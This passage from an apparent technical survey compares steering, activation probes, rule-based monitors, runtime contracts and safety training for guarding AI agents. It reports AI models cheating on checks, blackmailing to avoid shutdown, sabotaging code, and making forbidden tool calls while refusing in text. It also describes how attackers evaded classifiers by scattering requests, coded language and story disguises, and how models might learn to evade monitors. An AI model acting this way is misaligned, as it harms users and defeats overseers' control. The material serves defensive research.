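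Instructing Llama to stop and get back on track whenever it went off topic raised its rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 14.8%. Such an instruction could be an easy defence against hostile steering, but the model still made no explicit recovery in most trials. For operators who want steering to work, recovery is a problem, and switching off 26 features linked to self-correction lowered the rate only from 3.8% to 2.8%.

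McKenzie and colleagues point out that the model can't distinguish helpful steering from hostile steering, so stronger resistance to steering could also undermine safety measures such as steering toward honesty. They leave safety-relevant steering to future work. A model can easily recognise off-topic text as a mistake, but an answer steered toward honesty stays on topic and may trigger few restarts. An answer to a harmful request also stays on topic when an attacker has suppressed refusal, so this kind of recovery may offer little protection where it would be most useful.

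## Activation probes as runtime monitors

A probe reads a model's activations without changing them, so it avoids steering's risk of damaging behaviour that nobody meant to change. Ordinary software outside the model receives the probe's score and decides whether to let an answer through, stop it or send the exchange to a slower but better check. Runtime contracts also separate the check from the action that follows, but a probe can check what an answer is about as well as which tool the agent calls.

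### Scoring each token

A linear probe is the same kind of classifier that Herbster and colleagues used to find an honesty direction, but it serves as a detector. At each token t, it turns the activation hₜ into a score zₜ and then into pₜ, the estimated probability that the text is harmful:

zₜ = w · hₜ + b

pₜ = σ(zₜ)

With w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −3, the activation (2, 1) has a score of −1 and a probability of 0.27, while (4, 2) has a score of 1 and a probability of 0.73.

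A single token can score high by accident, for instance because a chemistry term appears in someone's homework. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, smoothed the probabilities with a moving average:

eₜ = αpₜ + (1 − α)eₜ₋₁

They set e₀ to 0 and α to 0.5, and took the highest eₜ as the score for the whole text. If one token has a probability of 0.9 and its neighbours have 0, the average eₜ rises only to 0.45 and then halves with each token. If three tokens in a row have 0.9, it rises to 0.45, 0.675 and then 0.79, which would cross a threshold of 0.7 at the third token.

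A plain average over the whole text would also smooth out accidental spikes, but it would hide a short harmful passage in a long prompt. In tests on prompts about biological weapons, a probe that used the plain average did worse than the smallest separate classifier, which used about 0.6% as much compute as the guarded model. The moving-average probe's performance fell between that of classifiers using 2% and 9% as much compute as the guarded model, and the probe itself used almost none.

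Training a probe to classify an answer while the model is still writing it is harder, because each training label covers a whole exchange. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe toward a 50% estimate on that paragraph. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) address this by averaging the scores over the latest 16 tokens and weighting each position's error in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ/τ), where z̄ₜ is the averaged score. With τ = 1, a position that averages −4 gets about 1/400 of the weight of one that averages 2. Scoring the opening paragraph as harmless then adds almost nothing to the training loss, even if the exchange later turns harmful, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange adds a lot.

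They estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-weight model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 20,000 times as many.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers, published in 2025, were separate models trained on examples that Anthropic generated from written rules about what its Claude models may help with. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. One classifier checked the prompt and another checked the answer. Attackers got past them by scattering a request across harmless-looking text or having the model answer in coded language. Anthropic therefore built an exchange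 classifier, which checks the answer together with the prompt.

The final system, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues designed to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, works as follows:

1. A linear probe scores every exchange as the model writes.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, the answer continues. This happens in about 94.5% of exchanges.
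3. Otherwise, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.
4. The system combines the two scores as 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier), and uses the result to decide whether to refuse.

Suppose the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −3. The combined score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so with a threshold of zero the answer would go through even though the probe flagged it.

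Combining a probe with a classifier helps because they make different mistakes. On recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tuned the weights of the two scores on the same data they used to report the benefit, but equal weights worked almost as well.

Two versions of *Constitutional Classifiers++* give headline figures for different systems. An earlier abstract reports a 5.4-fold reduction in compute and a refusal rate of 0.036% for a system with two separate classifiers and no probe. The version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, reports a 40-fold reduction and a refusal rate of 0.05% for the final system, which includes the probe. Both reductions are relative to a single exchange classifier.

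| System | Cost (first row = 100) | Serious attacks found per 1,000 attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

#### The arithmetic of a cascade

A system that sends only suspicious cases to a more expensive check is called a cascade. If the first stage costs c₁, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share f of cases, the average cost is:

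c₁ + f × c₂

Without a probe, the first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes about 10% of exchanges on to it. The average compute per exchange is therefore 0.333 + 0.10 = 0.433 times that of the second classifier. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of exchanges, which lowers the average to about 0.055. This 7.9-fold reduction is consistent with the eightfold saving that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report. Most of the saving comes from replacing the first classifier, which accounted for about 77% of the earlier cascade's compute. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

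The system refuses 500 requests per million, a rate of 0.05%. Anthropic's article calls this the rate on harmless requests, but the paper defines it as the share of all requests refused, so at most 500 per million are refused wrongly. The cascade without a probe refused 360 per million. Adding the probe greatly reduced the system's compute use but made it slightly more likely to refuse. Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, which compares 0.05% with the original 0.38%. The drop is about a third when compared with the 0.073% in the table's first row.

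A cascade saves money by letting a cheap first stage, the probe, clear most cases alone, so an attack that the probe misses never reaches the classifier. If the probe flags 95% of attacks and the classifier would catch 95% of those, together they stop only about 90%. ContrAgent's contracts don't have this weakness, because any one of them can reject a call. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a cascade sometimes outperformed its stronger stage alone on a fixed test set, because the weaker first stage screened out some of the stronger stage's false alarms. They warn that this advantage may disappear if attackers learn to write prompts that never trigger the first stage.

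#### Results of the attacks

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues paid people to attack each system, with bounties of up to $35,000. Attackers had to find a single method that got detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as serious if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious attack. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions.

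This is a strong result for a system that uses so little compute, but it doesn't establish that the final system is harder to break than the earlier cascade. At the earlier cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 serious attacks on average, and if attempts were independent, there would be a 48% chance of finding one or none. The earlier cascade's bounty programme also produced no attack that answered all eight questions in full. Experts working outside the programme later found such attacks, though they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

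### Probes on Gemini

Google DeepMind has also deployed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the experiments behind them, which used prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The main difficulty was that real prompts can be far longer than the ones used to train the probes. The long test prompts contained whole codebases, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

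| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Probe using only the highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 44.0% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

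A harmful request of 100 tokens makes up about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt, so it hardly affects the average score. Using only the highest-scoring tokens solves that problem, but then any of the 900,000 tokens could cause a false alarm. The third probe, which Kramár and colleagues chose for further tests, is a compromise that combines the scores within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result. They trained it only on short prompts. Training on long ones also worked but was 22 times as expensive.

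Gemini 2.5 Pro created the disguised attacks by rewriting each request as part of a story. The results give mixed support to Anthropic's argument that attackers will find a model's activations much harder to manipulate than its output. The chosen probe missed twice as many disguised attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash did by reading the text. On a set of publicly known jailbreaks, however, the probe missed 2.4%, compared with 8.7% for Flash. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the defence.

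Kramár and colleagues use a cascade with two thresholds. It allows prompts with very low probe scores, blocks those with very high scores, and sends the rest to a language model. Unlike Anthropic's probe, this one can block a request without a second check. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. They also report outperforming Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. By the cascade formula, sending 8% of prompts to Flash should cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them, so the one-fiftieth figure probably comes from a setting that sent fewer or shorter prompts.

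### GAVEL: rules over concepts

Each of these probes tests for one broad property, such as whether an exchange concerns a cyberattack. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) instead detects 23 narrower concepts, called cognitive elements, and uses rules that combine them. These elements include making a threat, creating content, discussing tax and telling someone to click on something.

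For each concept, they generate several hundred example sentences and ask the model to think about the concept while revising each one. They record activations from a range of layers as it writes, then train a small neural network to estimate which concepts are present. The network isn't a linear probe, but it does the same job. During a conversation, software marks each concept as present once it has appeared, and then evaluates the rules. The rule for phishing, in which a scammer tricks people into giving up information, is:

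*create content* and (*tell someone to click* or *tell someone to provide something* or *personal information*)

When a rule is met, the software can stop the model, substitute a prepared answer or steer the activations. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested only detection. In tests on nine kinds of misuse with Mistral-7B, a small open model, GAVEL wrongly flagged at most 2% of harmless conversations on closely related subjects. A classifier trained directly on each kind of misuse wrongly flagged 7% on average, and 35% for phishing. GAVEL added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 the model needed per token. It also worked in Spanish and Mandarin, although its examples were in English.

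The false-positive rate was much higher on ordinary conversations from one public collection, at 8.8%, and was 0.8% on another. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training examples and the misuse conversations, which may have made detection easier. Rozenfeld and colleagues leave to future work whether an attacker could get the harmful behaviour without triggering the concepts. In July 2026, SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* still described GAVEL as a research project.

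#### Compared with a contract over tool calls

As with ContrAgent's contracts, a person can read GAVEL's rules, change them without retraining anything, and find out which condition caused an alarm. The logic is exact in both systems, but GAVEL's inputs can be wrong. Its predicate *threaten* is a classifier's estimate, while ContrAgent's *refund* is true exactly when the agent calls the refund tool.

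GAVEL's rules also ignore order. In most of the experiments, once a concept was detected, it counted as present for the rest of the conversation. The rules also have no equivalent of "until", so they could not require an approval before a refund. They might also combine unrelated concepts. The rule for scams by fake tax officials requires both *threaten* and *taxation*. If the shop's agent explained the sales tax on a kettle and later warned that it would cancel an unpaid order, a detector that mistook the warning for a threat would trigger the rule.

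GAVEL can detect harm that involves no tool call. In one test, a model slipped promotion of itself into medical advice. GAVEL detected 73% of these conversations, while GPT-4 detected 24% by reading the text.

The two kinds of rule could also work together. When an agent falsely tells a customer that it has paid her refund, a concept detector might detect the claim but can't establish that it is false. The harness has the record of tool calls but may not detect the claim. A rule such as "the agent says it has paid, and the trajectory contains no refund" would need both the detector and the record. Neither Rozenfeld and colleagues nor Xiao and colleagues tested such a rule.

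### Choosing what happens after an alarm

The detector is separate from what happens after it fires, so a company can choose a response milder than a refusal. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. According to its documentation, if a safety classifier is triggered in one of Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 receive a refusal with a structured reason, unless they have chosen the same fallback.

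A mild response makes false alarms more tolerable, so a company can set its classifiers to trigger more easily. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 and accepted that the classifiers would block many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Most of the earlier fallbacks therefore involved questions that Anthropic later let Fable 5 answer.

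In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for all users after the US government placed export controls on both models in response to a reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that a new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

### Narrow coverage and access to the model

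A probe detects only the kind of harm its training examples represent. Anthropic's weapons probe does not detect refund fraud, and a cyberattack probe may miss a planted email that redirects a payment. Companies therefore add detectors one danger at a time. Cyber Security News reports that Anthropic introduced six probes for cybersecurity alone with Claude Opus 4.6. GAVEL makes it easier to add a rule, but only if the necessary concepts are already in its vocabulary. Otherwise someone must supply new examples and retrain the detector.

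Probes also need refitting when the model changes, because a direction in one model's activations does not transfer to another's. Rozenfeld and colleagues could reuse their example sentences and rules on four small models, but they needed a separate detector for each model.

When a shop rents its model, only the company that runs the model can use probes or steering, and that company doesn't know whether the shop approved a particular refund. The company can still tell the shop when a probe fires. If it sends a structured reason with a refusal, the shop's harness can treat the refusal as an event and hand the customer to a member of staff.

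## Comparison with training the model to behave safely

A shop that rents its model benefits from whatever safety training the developer gave the model. It also inherits the failures of that training, which it can counter only through its prompt and its harness. Training, internal interventions and contracts differ on six points that matter to anyone choosing between them:

| Criterion | Training | Steering and probes | Runtime contracts |
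|---|---|---|---|
| Situations nobody foresaw | The model may generalise and act sensibly | Cover only the directions or concepts someone chose | Cover only the rules someone wrote, unless they forbid everything unlisted |
| Firmness of the guarantee | A measured rate, with no guarantee for any one action | A measured rate, with no guarantee for any one answer | Certain for every call that goes through the check, if the rule and its inputs are right |
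| Speed of change | A training run, then new safety tests | Often minutes to find a direction, then new safety tests | Minutes to edit a rule, then a review of its wording |
| Cost per use | Nothing beyond running the model | About 1% more compute for Anthropic's weapons classifiers | Under a millisecond per call in ContrAgent |
| Who can apply it | The developer, or anyone able to fine-tune the model | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the harness |
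| Visibility of failure | Low, since a bad answer can look like a good one | Low, since misses and side effects show up mainly in tests | High for a blocked call, low where no rule exists |

Retraining is slow partly because it can unintentionally change other behaviour. Ostermann and colleagues rated methods of adapting models on eight criteria, using published results rather than new tests. They describe training on human feedback as reliable for following instructions, but say it is expensive and tends to change behaviour globally. They rate steering as well targeted, though that rating seems too high given its side effects. They consider the evidence on combining several steering directions mixed.

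### What a list of rules leaves out

Training has its clearest advantage in situations nobody foresaw. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses the economics of contracts between people to explain why such situations are unavoidable. A complete contingent contract between an employer and a worker would settle what the worker receives for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because drafters don't think of everything, some terms cost too much to work out or enforce, and courts can't verify some facts. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, for example, has no terms for hurricanes or rotten peas. People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom supply the missing terms.

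The shop's refund contract has similar gaps. Suppose the manufacturer recalls a kettle because it can catch fire. The shop would probably want to refund the full $50, but the $42 limit blocks the payment, and no rule requires the agent to warn customers to stop using the kettle. An agent with good judgment would give the warning anyway and pass the refund to a colleague.

Some contracts are incomplete on purpose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe parties who leave a term open because they expect to know more later, or because a third party will be better able to settle it. A runtime contract that refers unlisted cases to a person does the same. This is sensible when such cases are rare, but if the agent meets them often, the shop will need a lot of staff to handle them.

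Their argument is mainly about reward functions, the formulas that score a system's behaviour during training, so it does not favour training as such. In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system circled the targets that earned points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in reward functions are routine and largely unavoidable. A developer writing a reward function can overlook a case just as easily as a shop writing a contract. They recommend research on systems that can fill the gaps as people do, by drawing on the norms around an agreement.

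OpenAI gives a related reason for its October 2026 changes to its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models that take more consequential actions need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The company still wants them to be subject to human oversight. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company admits current models don't yet fully reflect these goals.

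### Teaching the reasons behind the rules

The best evidence that training can cover cases that contracts miss comes from tests of agentic misalignment. In a typical test, a model working as a company's agent learns that it is about to be shut down and could prevent this through blackmail, espionage or copying itself elsewhere. Contracts handle blackmail poorly, because the agent can commit it by emailing a colleague, without breaking any rule on tools or recipients.

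A team led by Chloe Li in the Anthropic Fellows Program tested Model Spec Midtraining. Developers usually train a model on general text and then fine-tune it on examples of good behaviour. The new method adds a stage in between, in which the model trains on generated memos, reports and case studies that discuss the intended values and the reasons for them. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that this cut the average misalignment rate of Qwen3-32B from 54% to 7%. Deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training a model to reason about a written specification, cut it to 14%. On Qwen2.5-32B, the new method cut the rate from 68% to 5%, compared with 48% for deliberative alignment. It also needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data for comparable results.

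In a smaller experiment, the same fine-tuning examples produced different behaviour in unrelated areas, depending on the explanation the model had read beforehand. The team trained two copies of a model on different documents, then fine-tuned both on the same preferences about cheese. The first copy's documents explained the preferences by pro-American values, and the second's explained them by affordability. After fine-tuning, the first copy favoured pro-American positions on policy, while the second favoured accessible products in art and fashion.

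Specifications that explained their values also generalised better than bare lists of rules. Models trained on rules alone tended to reinterpret them to justify harmful behaviour, for instance by treating their own deletion as an irreversible action that a rule forbade. A harness avoids this problem because it can't reinterpret its rules, but it also can't detect when a rule no longer serves its purpose. The Decoder notes that the team studied only one form of misalignment and did not test whether the improvement persists under stronger training pressure, such as reinforcement learning.

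Anthropic has tested similar ideas on its own Claude models, including under reinforcement learning. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant turned down temptations much like those in the tests. This only reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such transcripts reduced it to about 1%.

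They then tried examples in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. This data looks much less like the tests, since the model calls no tools and its own survival isn't at stake. With 3 million tokens, it worked as well as the larger set of transcripts, which had about 85 million. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%.

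In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few if any of the stories involved blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues also put several versions of a small Claude model through reinforcement learning, and the versions trained on such documents kept their advantage. Anthropic has used these methods since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests. Kutasov and colleagues caution that this score cannot rule out harmful behaviour in other scenarios.

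Such failures still occur in newer models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers while acting as autonomous agents. The report consists of case studies, so it is better evidence that these failures occur than of how often they occur.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

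Developers often measure safety training by whether a model refuses harmful requests in conversation. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested whether models that refuse in text also refrain from acting. They gave six models tools from regulated settings such as finance and pharmaceuticals, then made requests the models should refuse, mostly using jailbreaks. A program recorded every attempt at a forbidden tool call. In one run, a model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols but also called tools to query clinical data and export a document with forbidden settings.

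Cartagena and Teixeira found that models sometimes refused in text but attempted a forbidden call. Even when the prompt told the models to check that each action was authorised, this happened in 219 runs, or about 5%. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made forbidden calls in 79% of the runs where it refused in text, compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These figures probably overstate how often a model refuses a request and deliberately carries it out anyway. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the text after the last tool call, so a model that looked up the data and then decided not to share it would count as refusing. In a third of the runs, a contract blocked the forbidden calls, and a model that then wrote "I cannot access this" might count too. Still, either kind of run would be a serious failure in an agent whose tool could transfer money.

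Claude's overall record in these tests also makes its judgment about tools look better than it is. With a neutral prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models, but it called no tools in 74% of its runs. In runs with at least one call, all the models, including Claude, avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. An agent that is safe because it rarely acts may become less safe when a company uses it for tasks that require action.

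*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha et al., 2026) found the same gap in five open models. Each model received every harmful request twice, first in plain chat and then with tools available. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. Because this rate covers only refused requests, a model could not score well or badly just by refusing often. However, the two versions of each request were worded differently. The version with tools named a specific tool, which may have made the request look like routine work.

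The gap may come from what developers have trained on so far rather than a limit of training itself. Kutasov and colleagues report that nearly all of the safety training for Claude 4 used conversations without tools. When they added tool definitions and more varied instructions to some of the training conversations, the model improved faster on the agentic tests, even though the conversations never required the tools. Better training could narrow the gap, but a company can't tell from a model's refusals in chat whether the model was trained this way.

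### Measuring what training achieved

Safety tests are more informative when they differ from the training data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios that resembled the blackmail test. But according to Kutasov and colleagues, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those scenarios. The training had improved the test score without correcting the wider problem, and had made that problem harder to detect.

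A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test. Kutasov and colleagues chose models that Anthropic had pretrained before it published the blackmail scenarios, so the models couldn't recognise the scenarios from their training text. Even then, how a model interpreted the situation seemed to affect its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers suspect that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as fiction about AI often does. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

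A contract avoids part of this problem because its monitor gives the same verdict on a $50 refund whether or not the model suspects it is being tested. But the model may still attempt more or fewer violations in real use than in tests, so any estimate of how many get past the monitor is uncertain too.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's evidence on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to alignment training or safeguards. They considered the evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also came to think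 that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so their criticism applies to runtime measures as well as training.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues state that their conclusions did not change while the company was checking it.

#### How much trained models differ

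Cheating is easier to measure than a hidden tendency to cause catastrophe. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often agents cheat, for instance by satisfying an automatic check without doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each had a rate of 4.1%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the highest rates, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

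These results are encouraging about what training can achieve, but they also mean that a buyer can't assume a recent model is well behaved. Even at the lowest rate, 0.8%, an agent that had 1,000 chances to cheat each day would cheat about eight times a day. The scenarios deliberately offer a chance to cheat, so the rate per ordinary task may be much lower, although Gray Swan says agents encounter such chances many times a day.

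Model rankings depend on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most honest model on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Its cheating rate was 11%, and the next best model's was 39%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. But Gray Swan's comparison placed four OpenAI models ahead of Opus 5.5. An organization choosing a model would do better to test it on tasks like its own than to rely on either ranking.

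Training can also cause cheating. If developers reward a model for passing a check, it may learn to pass the check without doing the work. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks and recorded cheating in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the institute found no clear link between cheating and capability, and concluded that training techniques substantially shaped the behaviour. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong in fewer than half of cases, so asking them was not a reliable way to detect cheating. An external record of the run, of the kind Ng and colleagues require, is more useful for this purpose.

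### Head-to-head tests

None of these studies tests training, steering and contracts on the same agent with the same tasks. The available comparisons pair two or three methods, often with prompting as one of them. Herbster and colleagues cite two studies from 2025, one of them AXBENCH, in which both prompting and fine-tuning outperformed steering. For unsafe tool calls, the experiments by Gupta and colleagues allow a more specific comparison between prompting and steering. The table gives the share of requests refused in chat that still led to an unsafe call when tools were available, with a neutral prompt and with one that added safety reminders:

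| Model | Neutral prompt | Prompt with safety reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 11% |
| Mistral-7B | 25% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 8% | 4% |

The reminders helped some models a great deal but barely helped Mistral. Steering toward refusal could nearly eliminate unsafe calls, but only at strengths that also stopped the model from using tools for harmless requests or damaged its output. Gupta and colleagues also tried a gentler intervention. For each request with tools, they reset the activation's component along the refusal direction to its value in the matching chat request. This prevented 13% to 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model, but the model usually made no call at all instead of a safer one.

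The same direction was more useful as a probe. A lower component along it predicted unsafe calls in all five models, with scores of 0.76 to 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A company that runs its own model might therefore use the direction to decide when a call needs a closer check, without changing the activations.

The case for steering is stronger when the prompt itself is the problem, since a shop's own safety prompt can't help if an attacker has replaced it. Herbster and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B instructions to hide its mistakes from the person affected, then steered it toward honesty. The steered answers scored roughly 62 to 77 out of 100 for honesty, depending on the method, and remained mostly coherent. In longer conversations, adding the same vector to every token made the model repeat itself, though the conditional methods reduced this.

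Cartagena and Teixeira compared prompts with contracts. Adding safety instructions raised the share of runs in which GPT-5.2 attempted no forbidden call from 31% to 73%, and all six models improved. Contracts had no detectable effect on attempts but reduced leaks. A leak is a run in which a model attempts a forbidden call and then includes personal data in its answer. With a neutral prompt, contracts reduced the leak rate by between 6 percentage points for Claude and 31 for GLM-4.7. Safety instructions lowered GLM's leak rate by a similar amount, from 57% to 31%, averaged over runs with and without contracts.

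The contracts did not stop every leak. GLM's leak rate averaged 57% with a neutral prompt, so it was roughly 36% with the contracts active, if silent monitoring made no difference to its behaviour. The contracts hid personal data in tool results by matching patterns, a method that can miss some of the data. They ran on Edictum, an open-source library that appears to be Cartagena's own project.

Prompting is the cheapest of these methods and the only one, apart from contracts, that every developer can use, but its effects are hard to predict. When a prompt encouraged DeepSeek V3.2 to use its tools more, the model made fewer tool calls overall, which raised the share of runs without a forbidden call from 21% to 50%. Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain the drop in calls. On SOPBench, rules in the prompt also led the agent to refuse valid requests.

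### Adding a gate to a trained model

A shop doesn't have to choose between a well-trained model and a contract, but how much it gains from using both depends on which violations each one prevents. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an agent attempts a violation in 5% of runs, and a gate in the harness misses 10% of attempts. The share of runs with a successful violation is then:

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%

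In 10,000 runs, the agent makes 500 attempts, the gate blocks 450 and 50 get through. Now suppose the developer improves the model's training, and the number of attempts falls from 500 to 200. The number that get through depends on which 300 attempts disappear:

| Attempts that training removes | Attempts left | Gate's miss rate | Violations that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 10% | 50 (0.5%) |
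| 270 the gate would catch, 30 it would miss | 200 | 10% | 20 (0.2%) |
| 290 the gate would catch, 10 it would miss | 200 | 20% | 40 (0.4%) |
| 300 the gate would catch, none it would miss | 200 | 25% | 50 (0.5%) |
| 260 the gate would catch, 40 it would miss | 200 | 5% | 10 (0.1%) |

If training removes the attempts the gate catches and the attempts it misses in equal proportion, the gate's miss rate stays at 10% and violations fall by 60%, from 50 to 20. If training removes only attempts that the gate would have caught, the miss rate rises to 25% and the same 50 violations get through. In this second case, multiplying the new attempt rate of 2% by the old miss rate of 10% would wrongly predict 20 violations.

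In general, let a be the share of runs with an attempt before the new training, m the gate's original miss rate, and r the share of otherwise missed attempts that the new training prevents. The share of runs with a successful violation is then:

a × m × (1 − r)

This formula excludes attempts that the gate would have caught, so preventing them adds nothing to safety while the gate works. Preventing them still avoids interruptions and provides protection if the gate fails or someone switches it off.

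In practice, r could be high or low. Gates tend to miss harms that depend on meaning, such as a blackmail email or a refund to the right account for the wrong reason. Training that teaches the reasons behind rules reduced blackmail, which suggests it could prevent some of the violations a gate misses. Training against a list of obvious violations would probably add less, because the gate's rules are likely to cover the same ones.

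r could even be negative. Mantas Mazeika, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, told IT Brew that models may learn in training that the most efficient way to earn a reward is to evade their monitors. Such a model would make fewer attempts that a gate can catch and more that it can't, so the attempt rate in the harness's logs would fall while the number of successful violations rose.

The example also assumes that adding a gate doesn't change how often the agent attempts a violation. Cartagena and Teixeira found no significant difference in attempts between runs with and without enforcement, although their test could have missed a change of up to about 10 percentage points. The models learned of the contracts only when a call failed, and a model that expects a gate may behave differently. In one run, Claude recognised a jailbreak and decided not to go along with it, but then tried to read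 four production secrets anyway, reasoning that the tools' own access controls would decide whether the user had permission. The contracts blocked those calls. Without them, the model would have obtained the secrets.

Better training can also reduce the share of a gate's alarms that are correct. Suppose the gate wrongly blocks something in 1% of runs that contain no violation. Before training, it raises 450 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so 83% are correct. If training removes attempts evenly, the gate raises 180 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only 65% are correct. Staff may then be tempted to loosen the gate, although it still stops 180 violations.

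To find out what the new training added, the shop would have to estimate how many violations get past the gate before and after the training. The gate's log can't show this because it records only the attempts the gate caught. The shop could have people review a random sample of the runs the gate allowed, but at a violation rate of 0.5%, a sample of 1,000 runs would contain only about five violations.

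## Training with signals from inside the model

Developers can also use a model's activations while they train it. They can use a probe to help decide which behaviour to reward, and steering can change what the model learns from its data. Each method produces a new set of weights, and nobody has to read or change activations once the model is in use.

### A probe score in the reward

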